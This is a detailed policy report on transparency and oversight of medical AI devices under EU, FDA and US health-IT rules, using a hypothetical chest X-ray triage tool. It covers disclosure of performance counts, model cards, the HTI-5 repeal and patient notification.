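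The greater risk to oversight is that companies label everything confidential and authorities do not challenge them. The MHRA's refusal to release material about Babylon's chatbot shows how little the public may learn even when a regulator shares a critic's concerns. A developer could make disclosure easier by marking the passages that contain trade secrets and giving a reason for each. The X-ray tool's architecture might deserve protection, but the number of collapsed lungs it missed probably does not.

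### What a submission to the FDA contains

In the United States, the FDA itself reviews the developer's evidence. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what to include for devices that use AI. The FDA based it partly on its experience of reviewing such devices, and it covers 510(k) clearance as well as the more demanding routes to market. For the X-ray tool, the main sections would contain the following:

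| Section of the submission | What the developer would supply |
|---|---|
| Device description | What the tool does, which X-ray machines it works with, who uses it and where |
| User interface and labelling | The screens that radiologists see, and the instructions |
| Risk assessment | The missed case on a portable X-ray, and other hazards |
| Data management | Where the 24,000 images came from and how the team labelled them |
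| Model description and development | How the team built the model and chose its threshold |
| Validation | Test results, including those for patient subgroups |
| Performance monitoring | How the developer will notice if the tool gets worse after sale |
| Cybersecurity | How the developer protects the tool against attack |
| Public summary | The information that people outside the FDA will see |

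Under the draft, the device description should compare the degree of automation with current care and explain how the output fits into a clinician's work. If users can change settings, the developer should state who may change them and how other users can tell that they have been changed. A hospital that could choose its own flagging threshold would need to know how the tool performs at each available setting, so the developer should also provide performance ranges and the reasons for offering those settings.

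The word "validation" can cause confusion in a file meant for both the EU and US markets. Under the AI Act, developers use validation data to tune a model and test data to evaluate it independently. The FDA uses "validation" for the evidence that the finished device meets its users' needs, and it asks developers not to use the word for tuning. A developer that tells the FDA it measured sensitivity on its "validation set" could therefore appear to be reporting an independent test when it used tuning data. Calling the three datasets "training", "tuning" and "test" in the internal record, with a note on the AI Act's terms, would prevent this.

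The January 2025 document is a draft marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put a final version on its B-list, which is for documents that the agency's device centre publishes as resources permit. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, but the listing does not show whether the FDA published the final version, so developers should check for one before they prepare a submission. Until a final version replaces it, the draft's list is still a useful guide to what reviewers may ask for, though neither version would be binding.

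FDA reviewers can request more information, and developers can discuss unusual test methods with them before submitting. Unlike EU assessors, however, the FDA generally does not check whether a company follows the quality rules when it reviews a 510(k). A developer may therefore start selling its tool before any American official has examined how the company approves changes or handles complaints, which usually happens only at an inspection.

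### Whether inspectors should read internal audits

Since February 2026, a new quality rule has allowed FDA inspectors to read a company's internal audit reports, management reviews and supplier audit reports. Under the previous rule, an inspector could check that the company had an audit procedure and ask a manager to certify in writing that the audits had taken place, but could not normally read the findings. The new rule incorporates ISO 13485, which does not exempt these reports from inspection, and the FDA chose not to add an exemption.

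For AI developers, the supplier audits may be the most revealing. Suppose the X-ray company pays a contractor to label images, and the company's auditor finds that one of the contractor's staff mistook skin folds for collapsed lungs. Under the old rule, the company could have withheld that report from inspectors. An inspector can now read it and ask whether anyone relabelled the images and retrained the model.

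Critics of the change fear that auditors will write less if they know a regulator may read their reports. This is plausible because an FDA inspection can lead to a public warning letter, and lawyers for an injured patient may then look for the report behind it. A cautious company could deliver bad news in a meeting rather than in writing, downgrade a serious finding to an "observation", or have its lawyers commission the audit to try to keep it privileged. Any of these would leave the company's own engineers with a poorer record.

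The effect will probably be limited. Notified bodies have long been able to read internal audit reports when they check a quality system, so companies that sell in Europe already write these reports with an outside reader in mind. Although a notified body cannot issue an FDA warning letter, it can suspend a certificate, which is also a serious threat. The old exemption was also narrower than it might seem, because inspectors could already examine the corrective actions that followed an audit.

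It is too early to tell from data whether the critics are right. If they are, serious findings should fall after February 2026 while complaints and recalls do not, and the fall should be largest in companies that sell only in the United States. The FDA could reduce the incentive to conceal problems by being much more lenient about faults that a company found and fixed than about those its auditors missed. On balance, opening the reports seems justified, because an audit that nobody outside the company can read gives little assurance that managers acted on it.

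### Whether there are enough assessors

Legal access achieves little if nobody has the time or skill to use it. The EU has 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR, but these counts do not show how many of their staff can examine a training dataset. The number of such specialists could affect how much assessment gets done more than the number of bodies does.

The Omnibus introduced codes that will show a little more about what each notified body can assess. A body will hold one code for the type of product and another for the type of AI. The X-ray tool would need a body with the codes for medical devices and for machine learning that processes images. If the developer rebuilt the tool on a general-purpose model, the second code would be the one for generative AI. A total for the whole EU could therefore hide a shortage of bodies with the codes a developer needs.

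Some bodies already designated to assess medical devices may assess AI requirements without waiting for designation under the AI Act. An authority must already have checked their independence and competence against certain parts of the Act, and the records of their current designation must show this. Meeting this condition could be difficult for a body whose last full assessment took place before the Act existed.

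These bodies must apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028. A recital, which explains the law but does not create duties, describes their interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would expire about six months before the high-risk duties begin for devices. The binding article sets only the application deadline and does not cover what happens to a body whose application is still pending. The Commission could prevent much trouble by clarifying this early.

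Team-NB warns of a "failed implementation" for medical devices, but it is not neutral, because notified bodies would benefit from an easier designation procedure. Its claim that late technical standards will make assessments more complex is still credible. Without an agreed standard, an assessor has to judge whether the developer's method is good enough as well as whether the developer followed it.

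New time limits for device assessments will apply from 25 February 2027. Arnold & Porter's *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments* (2026) gives these maximums:

| Stage | First certificate | Change to a certified device |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the application or planned change | 30 days | 30 days |
| Quality system audit | 120 days | Up to 90 days for any further assessment |
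| Assessing the product | 90 days | Included in the 90 days above |
| Issuing the decision or certificate | 20 days | 20 days |
| Total if each stage follows the last | 260 days | 140 days |

The real wait could be longer, because the clock stops while the company answers questions, and the limits for the audit and the product assessment start only when the notified body begins that work. A file could spend months in a queue without breaching either limit, and a queue is the most likely result of having too few assessors. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) submissions within 90 days, also excluding the time companies take to answer its questions.

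For a company that retrains its model every year, 140 days is a large part of the interval between versions. Developers therefore have a strong reason to describe future updates in the original file, so that the notified body can check them in advance. This saves both sides time but makes the first review harder, because the assessor has to judge tests that the developer will run on models that do not exist yet.

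Notified bodies will also have to measure how long their assessments take and what they cost, for contracts signed after 25 May 2027. Annual reporting starts on 1 January 2028. Manufacturers will then be able to compare notified bodies on speed and price, but not on how often each body opened a dataset, ran its own test or refused a certificate. Competition could therefore favour the least thorough assessors. Publishing those counts without naming the manufacturers would reveal no trade secrets.

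Software may relieve some of the pressure. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* covers a conference panel on how notified bodies and manufacturers already use AI. An assessor could use it to check that every published figure matches a test report, or to search thousands of training images for chest drains. The notified body would need to keep the material on systems it controls, because pasting a client's file into a public chatbot could breach the confidentiality the company relied on when it shared information candidly. It would still need someone who knows enough medicine to think of searching for drains.

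## Informing hospitals and clinicians

A hospital that buys the hypothetical X-ray tool gets the instructions for use, any summary the developer chooses to offer, and answers to the questions it thinks to ask, but it will not see the file that the notified body or the FDA examined. The staff who buy the tool and those who use it need different parts of the information the hospital receives.

### What buyers and bedside users need

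A purchasing committee may spend weeks evaluating a tool, and it can refuse the product or require a trial first. Its main problem is judging whether results from a few other hospitals apply to its own patients. To do this, it needs to know which sites and machines the test images came from, how the developer confirmed each diagnosis, and how many cases each result is based on. It also needs facts that would not help in treating an individual patient, such as who funds the developer and how much notice the hospital will get before an update.

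A radiologist looking at a flagged image may have less than a minute. She wants to know how often the tool's flags are right in her hospital, and whether it does badly on this kind of image. She also needs to know that an unflagged image may still show a collapsed lung. Results for a dozen subgroups help her only if the patient belongs to one in which the tool fails, and then the warning needs to be on the screen because she will not go looking for it.

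One document can hardly serve both a hospital's committee and its clinicians. The committee could sensibly read the long version and write a half-page summary for the clinicians. The developer cannot write this summary alone, because some of its most important numbers depend on the hospital.

### The instructions for use, item by item

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For medical devices this duty begins on 2 August 2028, although the MDR already requires instructions that cover the intended purpose, performance and remaining risks. Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents. The entries on the right are for the X-ray tool as its developer first tested it, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

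| Article 13(3) | What the instructions must cover | A useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The developer's identity and contact details | A safety contact whom hospitals can reach at night |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Flags suspected untreated collapsed lung in adult hospital patients, so that radiologists read those X-rays first |
| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything likely to affect them | Caught 48 of 60 collapsed lungs and raised 94 false alarms on 940 other X-rays. Images from portable machines may give worse results |
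| (b)(iii) | Uses, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks | Leaving unflagged X-rays until the morning would delay treatment for patients whom the tool misses |
| (b)(iv) | Features that help explain an output, where applicable | Shading shows which area influenced the score. It is not evidence that the flag is right |
| (b)(v) | Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Caught 38 of 40 collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 10 of 20 without. Not tested on children |
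| (b)(vi) | Requirements for the input, and relevant facts about the training and test data, when appropriate | Frontal X-rays only. All training images came from three hospitals |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | How many flags to expect, and how many will be right, at several levels of prevalence |
| (c) | Changes planned at the time of the first assessment | Yearly retraining. Hospitals receive the test results before each update |
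| (d) | Human oversight measures | A radiologist reads every image, flagged or not |
| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | A monthly check that images from every machine still reach the tool |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant | How to export the score, threshold and version number for each image |

The entry on chest drains is the most useful one in the table, but it comes under an item that applies only "when appropriate", and the developer is the first to decide when that is. Item (b)(ii) also lets the developer choose the measure of accuracy, and it does not mention the number of test cases or how common the condition was among them. A developer could write "89.4% accurate" and argue that it had complied. An assessor who wants more can cite item (b)(vii), since nobody can interpret a flag without knowing how often flags are right.

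The instructions also determine some of the hospital's duties, because Article 26 requires a deployer to follow them when using and monitoring the system. Developers therefore have a reason to add warnings, since each one moves some responsibility onto the hospital. A warning such as "users must independently verify all results" is a bad sign for a tool that hospitals buy to save time. For each warning, the committee can ask the developer what a radiologist should do differently. If the developer has no answer, the warning probably protects only the developer.

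### Why the same flag means less in another hospital

In the developer's test, where 6% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, 48 of the tool's 142 flags were right, or 34%.

Now suppose a hospital runs the tool on a set of X-rays in which only 2% show a collapsed lung, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 1,000 images, 20 show the condition and the tool catches 16. It also raises false alarms on 10% of the other 980, which makes 98. Only 16 of its 114 flags (14%) are correct. Radiologists at this hospital would see about six false alarms for every correct flag, compared with about two at the test hospitals.

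| Collapsed lungs per 1,000 X-rays | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 60 | 48 | 94 | 34% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

A committee can do this calculation on paper with the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate:

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8

A flag multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by eight. At 2% prevalence, the odds are 20 to 980 before the flag and 160 to 980 after it, so a flagged patient has a 14% chance (160 out of 1,140) of having a collapsed lung.

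The hospital has to supply the prevalence itself, usually by counting diagnoses in its old radiology reports. A small count gives a rough estimate. If the staff find 20 collapsed lungs in 1,000 reports, the true prevalence could plausibly be from 1.3% to 3.1%, and the share of correct flags from about 10% to 20%.

When a condition is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. At 2% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 68% to 88%, the full width of its confidence interval, increases that share only from 12% to 15%. Raising specificity from 85% to 95% increases it from 10% to 25%. Buyers who compare products mainly by how much disease they catch may therefore choose one with so many false alarms that their radiologists soon learn to ignore its flags.

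Sensitivity and specificity often change between hospitals, because a hospital with a different prevalence usually has different patients too. Suppose the 2% are all untreated emergency patients, so none has a drain. The tool caught only half of such patients in the test. It would now find 10 of the 20 and still raise 98 false alarms, so 9% of its flags would be correct. The calculation from the overall figures would have overestimated the share of correct flags and underestimated the number of missed patients.

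### The figures a disclosure must contain

Leaving this arithmetic to clinicians would be unwise. For *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues asked 61 doctors and medical students at a Boston-area hospital how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2%, which 14 of the 61 gave. The most common answer, from 27, was 95%.

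The format of the figures greatly affects how accurately doctors interpret them. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors similar problems, some with percentages and some with counts of patients. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time with percentages and 46% with counts. Since more than half the answers were still wrong with counts, the developer should also print the result of the calculation.

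The developer should report at least how many sick patients the tool flagged and missed, and how many healthy patients it flagged and did not flag. From these four counts a reader can calculate the sensitivity, the specificity, the prevalence in the test data, the share of flags that were correct and the width of each confidence interval, which no single percentage would allow. The developer should give the same counts for each group that the intended purpose depends on, which for this tool means untreated patients. It should also state the tool's version and flagging threshold.

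The disclosure must also state how the developer chose the test images. Developers often add extra positive cases to a test so that they can measure sensitivity more precisely. This artificially raises the prevalence, so the share of flags that are correct in the test is not a reliable guide to the share that would be correct in a real hospital.

Here is a poor disclosure for the purchasing committee:

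> The tool detects collapsed lung with 89.4% accuracy across a diverse population.

This one is better:

> We tested the tool on 1,000 consecutive X-rays from three hospitals that also supplied its training images. It flagged 48 of the 60 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung and 94 of the 940 that did not. Of the 20 patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain, it flagged 10. If 2% of your X-rays show a collapsed lung, we expect the tool to flag about 114 per 1,000, and 16 or fewer of those flags to be correct.

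The committee could then put this notice on the radiologists' screen: "At this hospital, about one flag in seven is correct. The tool misses up to half of untreated collapsed lungs, so read unflagged images as you normally would."

### Two formats for a model card

Model cards are meant to put such facts in a standard place. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance contains an example card and an example 510(k) summary that includes it. A hospital could therefore read the card on a public website before contacting the developer. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes US health systems and technology companies, publishes a card that developers can use for any health AI tool, including those the FDA never reviews.

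| | FDA draft | CHAI card |
|---|---|---|
| Products | AI devices that go through FDA review | Any AI tool used in healthcare |
| Legal force | None; it is a recommendation in a draft | None; developers use it voluntarily |
| Outside check | FDA reviewers see the evidence in the submission | None unless the buyer arranges one |
| Performance | Results of the tests that support the submission | Separate results for usefulness, fairness and safety, with an interpretation of each |
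| Developer's interests | Not among the topics in the draft's advice on labelling | Includes the source of funding |
| Upkeep | How the developer monitors performance | How the developer maintains the tool |

The two formats suit different readers. The FDA's advice on labelling focuses on the device, including its inputs and outputs, how much it automates, the data behind it and its known limits. CHAI's card has more of what a committee would want when comparing suppliers, such as whom the developer consulted. It also has a separate heading for fairness, so readers are more likely to notice if results by patient group are missing.

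For the same product, the figures on a card from an FDA submission deserve more trust than those on CHAI's card, because an FDA reviewer could compare them with the test report. A developer that gives inaccurate figures on CHAI's card risks only its reputation. Hospitals can get some of the benefit of both by asking for the CHAI card and requiring the developer to confirm in the contract that the card's figures match those it gave to the FDA.

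Neither format prevents an uninformative answer. A developer could enter "sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%" on either card and leave out the four counts.

### The American experiment with compulsory disclosure

The United States has tried making such information compulsory for AI in health-record software, through a rule known as HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for this software, published the rule on 9 January 2024 (ONC, 2024), and developers had to comply from 31 December that year, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

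Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors reported having certified software, according to the Federal Register (2025). A condition of certification therefore applied to software in almost every hospital in the country without a new law on AI.

HTI-1 covered any technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, as Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) set out. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are one example, and scores for the risk that a patient will return to hospital are another. For each such tool the developer had to supply 31 "source attributes". They included:

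- who developed the tool and who funded it
- what it produces, its intended use, and uses for which it is unsuitable
- whether it uses demographic data such as race, or data on social circumstances
- the data used to train and test it
- how well it performed, and its known risks
- how the developer maintains and monitors it

Software had to give users a plain-language description of these attributes, either on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). For some attributes, including external validation results, the developer could say that the information was not available. Even that was useful, because a committee could see that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere.

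The funding entry can reveal a conflict of interest. Nonalgorithmic points out that vendors in the Medicare pilot on advance approval of treatment receive part of their pay from the savings on denials. A hospital that knew this would read an approval tool's results differently.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of these tools and to keep the attributes up to date. The updating requirement received less attention than the cards, though it mattered more for noticing when a model was getting worse.

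The rule had a large gap. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software. If a hospital bought the X-ray tool separately and sent its flags into the patient record, the developer of the record software did not have to produce a card for it. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, says hospitals must supply the 31 attributes for models they build themselves. This seems inconsistent with a certification programme whose conditions bind software developers, but a hospital that followed the advice would have had better documentation of its models.

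### What HTI-5 removes, and why

In December 2025, when developers had been supplying the cards for less than a year, ONC proposed to drop them in a rule called HTI-5. The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, which is Sunday, 27 December. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, gives the date as 28 December 2026. The duty to supply the cards will have lasted three days short of two years.

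Under HTI-5, developers no longer have to display source attributes, carry out risk management or keep either up to date, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. They may still do all of this voluntarily.

ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that compliance work discouraged investment. Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost, and that the requirements affected a relatively limited group of developers. ONC also thought that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. More generally, ONC argues in the final rule that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give providers more choice.

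The point about competition has some merit. Writing a card costs about the same for a product with ten customers as for one with a thousand, so the expense is hardest on small companies. But the government's headline saving of $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it is not an estimate of what the cards cost.

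The small number of developers affected is a weak argument for removing the rule. If few companies had to write cards, the total burden was small, and those companies supply a great many hospitals. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the developer of their record software.

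The other two bodies of law do not fill the gap either. If ONC is right that clinicians rarely open such information, Congress has exempted many decision-support tools from FDA review partly because of a check that clinicians seldom make. ONC's finding supports closer FDA review at least as much as it supports less disclosure.

The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use factors such as race, sex or age. The cards listed this information. Hospitals will still have this duty after 28 December, but they will have lost the easiest way to find out.

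### The comments on the proposal

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed removing them. The California Attorney General's Office wrote to ONC about the proposal. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) warned that HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency mandate for clinical AI in certified records, but noted that some in the industry saw the mandate as a barrier to development.

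The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make record software, was "pleased" that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations. Its statement did not mention the cards, so it is only indirect evidence of what these companies thought of them.

ONC had also proposed removing all 13 criteria on privacy and security, but it kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed writes that providers feared they would have to check for these features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to write such features into a contract.

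Gayed, whose investment newsletter recommends shares in the record-software company Oracle, thinks ONC drew the line in the right place. In his view, security that buyers cannot easily verify should remain a federal matter, while the market can decide how a company explains its AI. But buyers cannot easily verify a model's training data either. A rural hospital that lacks the leverage to demand encryption also lacks the leverage to demand results by patient group, so the argument about bargaining power that ONC accepted for security applies almost unchanged to AI transparency.

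### Whether clinicians would act on the information

How often clinicians opened the cards is a poor measure of their value. Few people read the certificate in a lift either.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether information on the screen helps clinicians notice that a model is wrong. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and others from a model with a built-in bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned half the clinicians to also see an explanation, shown as shading on the chest X-ray.

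| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased model's shading highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive reader could have caught the bias. But the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and that gain could have been due to chance.

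The study used written cases in an online survey, and shading is a much vaguer warning than a sentence such as "this tool diagnoses pneumonia too often in patients over 80". Clinicians might do better with a warning that specific, but the developer or the hospital's own reviewers would first have to find the fault and write it down. The study is a good reason not to rely on the clinician at the bedside as the main safeguard against a bad model.

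### Whether purchasing committees read the cards

The Regulatory Review, like other opponents of HTI-5, argues that the cards were really for procurement and compliance staff. The argument is suspect because it came after clinicians had ignored the cards, and because the rule required that end users be able to open them from within the software. Still, some of the information on the cards, such as who funded the model, is useful only to a committee.

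Some evidence suggests that hospitals used the requirement. *Appendix C* lists the attributes as required when a hospital takes on a new AI tool, and reports that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards as their standard format. But these hospitals have the most staff for such work and could probably have obtained the information without the rule.

The survey that Nong and colleagues analysed predates the cards but shows more broadly what hospitals do with evidence. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have made these checks. Those that had not made them relied on what the developer told them or did not look into the matter. A standard card is most useful to those hospitals, but only if somebody there reads it, and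 hospitals without staff to test a model may also lack staff to read its card.

Even if few people read model cards, the cards could justify their cost by changing a few hospitals' decisions, since one hospital's decision affects thousands of patients. This is plausible but unproven. ONC could have tested it by asking hospitals how often a card had led them to reject a tool, change its settings or question the developer.

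A card can also have an effect that does not depend on readers, because a developer that must publish a result has a reason to improve it. For comparison, *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies and found that labels cut the calories people consumed by about 7%, while manufacturers cut the artificial trans fats in their products by about 64%. Removing an ingredient is much simpler than correcting a biased model, so the effect on AI developers would probably be smaller. It would also depend on the card showing an unflattering number rather than "not available".

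### Asking for the same information in a contract

Nonalgorithmic advises American hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update. The updates matter because a card for version 1.4 of the X-ray tool would be misleading once the hospital was running version 1.5.

The contract should also give the hospital the four counts, access to its own logs and time to test an update before it goes live. A model can perform worse at a new hospital than its developer reported, as a widely used sepsis model did, and the drop is hard to measure without the original counts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record how often staff override an alert or reverse a result. For the X-ray tool, a monthly tally of the flags that radiologists confirmed and rejected would soon show whether one in seven was the right figure to display on screen.

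Small hospitals could ask for these terms jointly, through the organisations that already buy supplies on their behalf. They can also ask whether the developer sells the same product in the EU. From August 2028, a developer that does so will have to write the Article 13 instructions anyway, and could send an American customer a copy with almost no extra work.

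## Informing patients and the public

Patients and the public need different information about medical AI. A patient needs to know that AI was used in her care and whom to ask if something seems wrong. An outside researcher needs enough published evidence to judge whether the product works. Hospitals mostly decide what patients are told, while developers and regulators decide what is published, so patients can be well informed about a product when the public is not, or the reverse.

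### What a patient must know before consenting

Before treating a patient, doctors must give her the facts that matter to her decision. In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), a US federal appeals court judged disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know. Roughly half of US states instead judge it by what a reasonable doctor would disclose. The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-centred test in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). Both cases concerned medical risks that a doctor had not mentioned, so they do not settle whether a doctor must mention software.

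*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the Canterbury test already covers AI. Courts treat the identity of the decision-maker as relevant when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan. The note proposes that patients should be told about AI once it changes from a background tool to a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The proposal would not give them a technical explanation, a veto or a right to care without AI.

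The comparison works best for software that reaches a diagnosis itself. It is weaker for the hypothetical X-ray tool because a radiologist reads every image, although the note does include software that reorders a worklist or steers a radiologist's attention. A patient who sued would also normally have to show that she, or a reasonable person in her place, would have chosen differently if she had known, and few people with chest pain would refuse an X-ray because software analyzes it first.

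### Notice and explanation under EU law

Consent to treatment is separate from permission to use data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital can usually process a patient's records because it needs them to provide care, so the tool may still process her X-ray even if she withholds consent. But she has a right to know what the hospital uses her data for and to get a copy, which should include the score the tool gave her X-ray if the score was kept.

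The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as such a decision when lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital could breach this restriction if its radiologists opened only the images that an AI system flagged. Where the restriction applies, patients can demand a clear explanation of how the system reached its result, as the court confirmed in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025).

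The AI Act adds two rights that seem suited to patients, but both apply only to systems listed in Annex III. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them and that they think has harmed their health, safety or rights. Neither right applies to a device that is high-risk only because a notified body must assess it.

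| Right | X-ray tool for radiologists | Same tool, also marketed for emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Information about data use, and a copy of the data (GDPR, Articles 13 to 15) | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Not while a radiologist reads every image | Possibly, if the software sets the order of treatment unchecked |
| Notice of talking to an AI (AI Act, Article 50) | No, because patients never interact with it | No, unless patients enter their own symptoms |
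| Notice that AI helps make a decision (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | No | Yes, once the Annex III rules begin on 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | No | Yes, from the same date, if the decision meets the conditions |

A patient's right to be told about a tool can therefore depend on how the tool is marketed. The MDR requires hospitals to give patients with implants a card identifying the device, but it has no equivalent requirement for software that reads patients' scans. A policy brief from Global Health Hub Germany (2026) concluded that the AI Act does not ensure that patients are meaningfully informed about AI in their care, which is correct for most AI devices.

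### California's rule on AI-written messages

Since 1 January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health. The messages must also explain how to reach a human. The label must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

The law also exempts any message that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed. This exemption gives clinics a good reason to have somebody check the drafts, but it rests on the assumption that the check works. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 doctors simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the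 errors on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

UC San Diego Health goes further than the exemption requires. Its notice tells patients that part of the message "was generated automatically" and names the doctor who reviewed and edited it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*. A patient who spots something odd then knows that the software may have made a mistake, which she could not tell from a doctor's signature alone.

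The California law does not apply to the X-ray tool because the tool sends nothing to patients. A broader Texas rule, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

### Whether to tell patients every time

Patients tend to say they want to know when AI is used in their care. Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reported that, in a Patients Association survey of 243 people, 71% thought it very important that patients be told. People who answer a charity's questions about AI probably care more about it than most, so the exact figure means little. The usual ethical argument for telling patients is that they can't make autonomous decisions about their care without knowing who or what is making the judgments.

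There is another argument, which I think deserves more weight in a discussion of oversight.

 

Suppose an AI triage tool does not flag a patient's X-ray, so it drops down the queue and her collapsed lung goes unnoticed until the next day. She can ask what the software did only if she knows about it. Otherwise, she will complain about the radiologist, and the developer may never hear of the case.

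The objections to notifying patients are also reasonable. ECG machines have printed automatic interpretations for decades, and hardly any doctors mention this to patients. A patient who gets a notice for every piece of software will soon stop reading them. Some patients may refuse a tool that would have helped them, and in an emergency nobody has time to discuss it. If staff start to treat a notice as the patient's acceptance of the risk, it can protect the hospital and leave the patient worse off.

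Disclosure may also make people trust good information slightly less. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) found that patients rated AI-drafted replies a little higher than human ones, but were a little less satisfied when told that AI was the author. The effect was small and gives little reason to withhold this information from patients. Members of UC San Diego Health's AI committee had also worried about alarming patients, but decided in favour of the notice.

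Most practical proposals call for some disclosure, but not a consent form for every tool. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, suggests sorting tools by risk, with only a general disclosure for the low-risk ones. Hospitals would still need a way to sort them, and one workable test is whether a tool can change what happens to a patient before a clinician has formed a view. The X-ray tool would count as higher-risk under this test because it determines whose image the radiologist reads first, while a spelling checker would not.

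Telling the patient need not mean asking her permission. Many hospitals could meet the duty, on paper, with a line like this in a privacy policy:

> We may use innovative technologies, including artificial intelligence, to support your care.

A few sentences on the X-ray report would be much more useful:

> Software (version 1.5) checked your X-ray for a collapsed lung and did not flag one. Dr Shah then read the image herself. The software misses some collapsed lungs, so contact us at once if your breathing gets worse. To ask about the software or report a concern, call the imaging department.

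The hospital's systems could fill in the version and the result automatically. But the hospital can write the sentence about missed cases only if the developer has disclosed those cases, a dependence between layers that Kiseleva and colleagues describe.

### What anyone can look up about a device

In the EU, the obvious place for an outsider to look up the tool is EUDAMED, the European database on medical devices, since an outsider cannot start from a patient's report. Registering devices there became compulsory on 28 May 2026, and manufacturers had until 28 November to add devices already on sale. An entry identifies the manufacturer, the product, its risk class and its certificate, and it may contain critical warnings. It has no field for sensitivity or training data.

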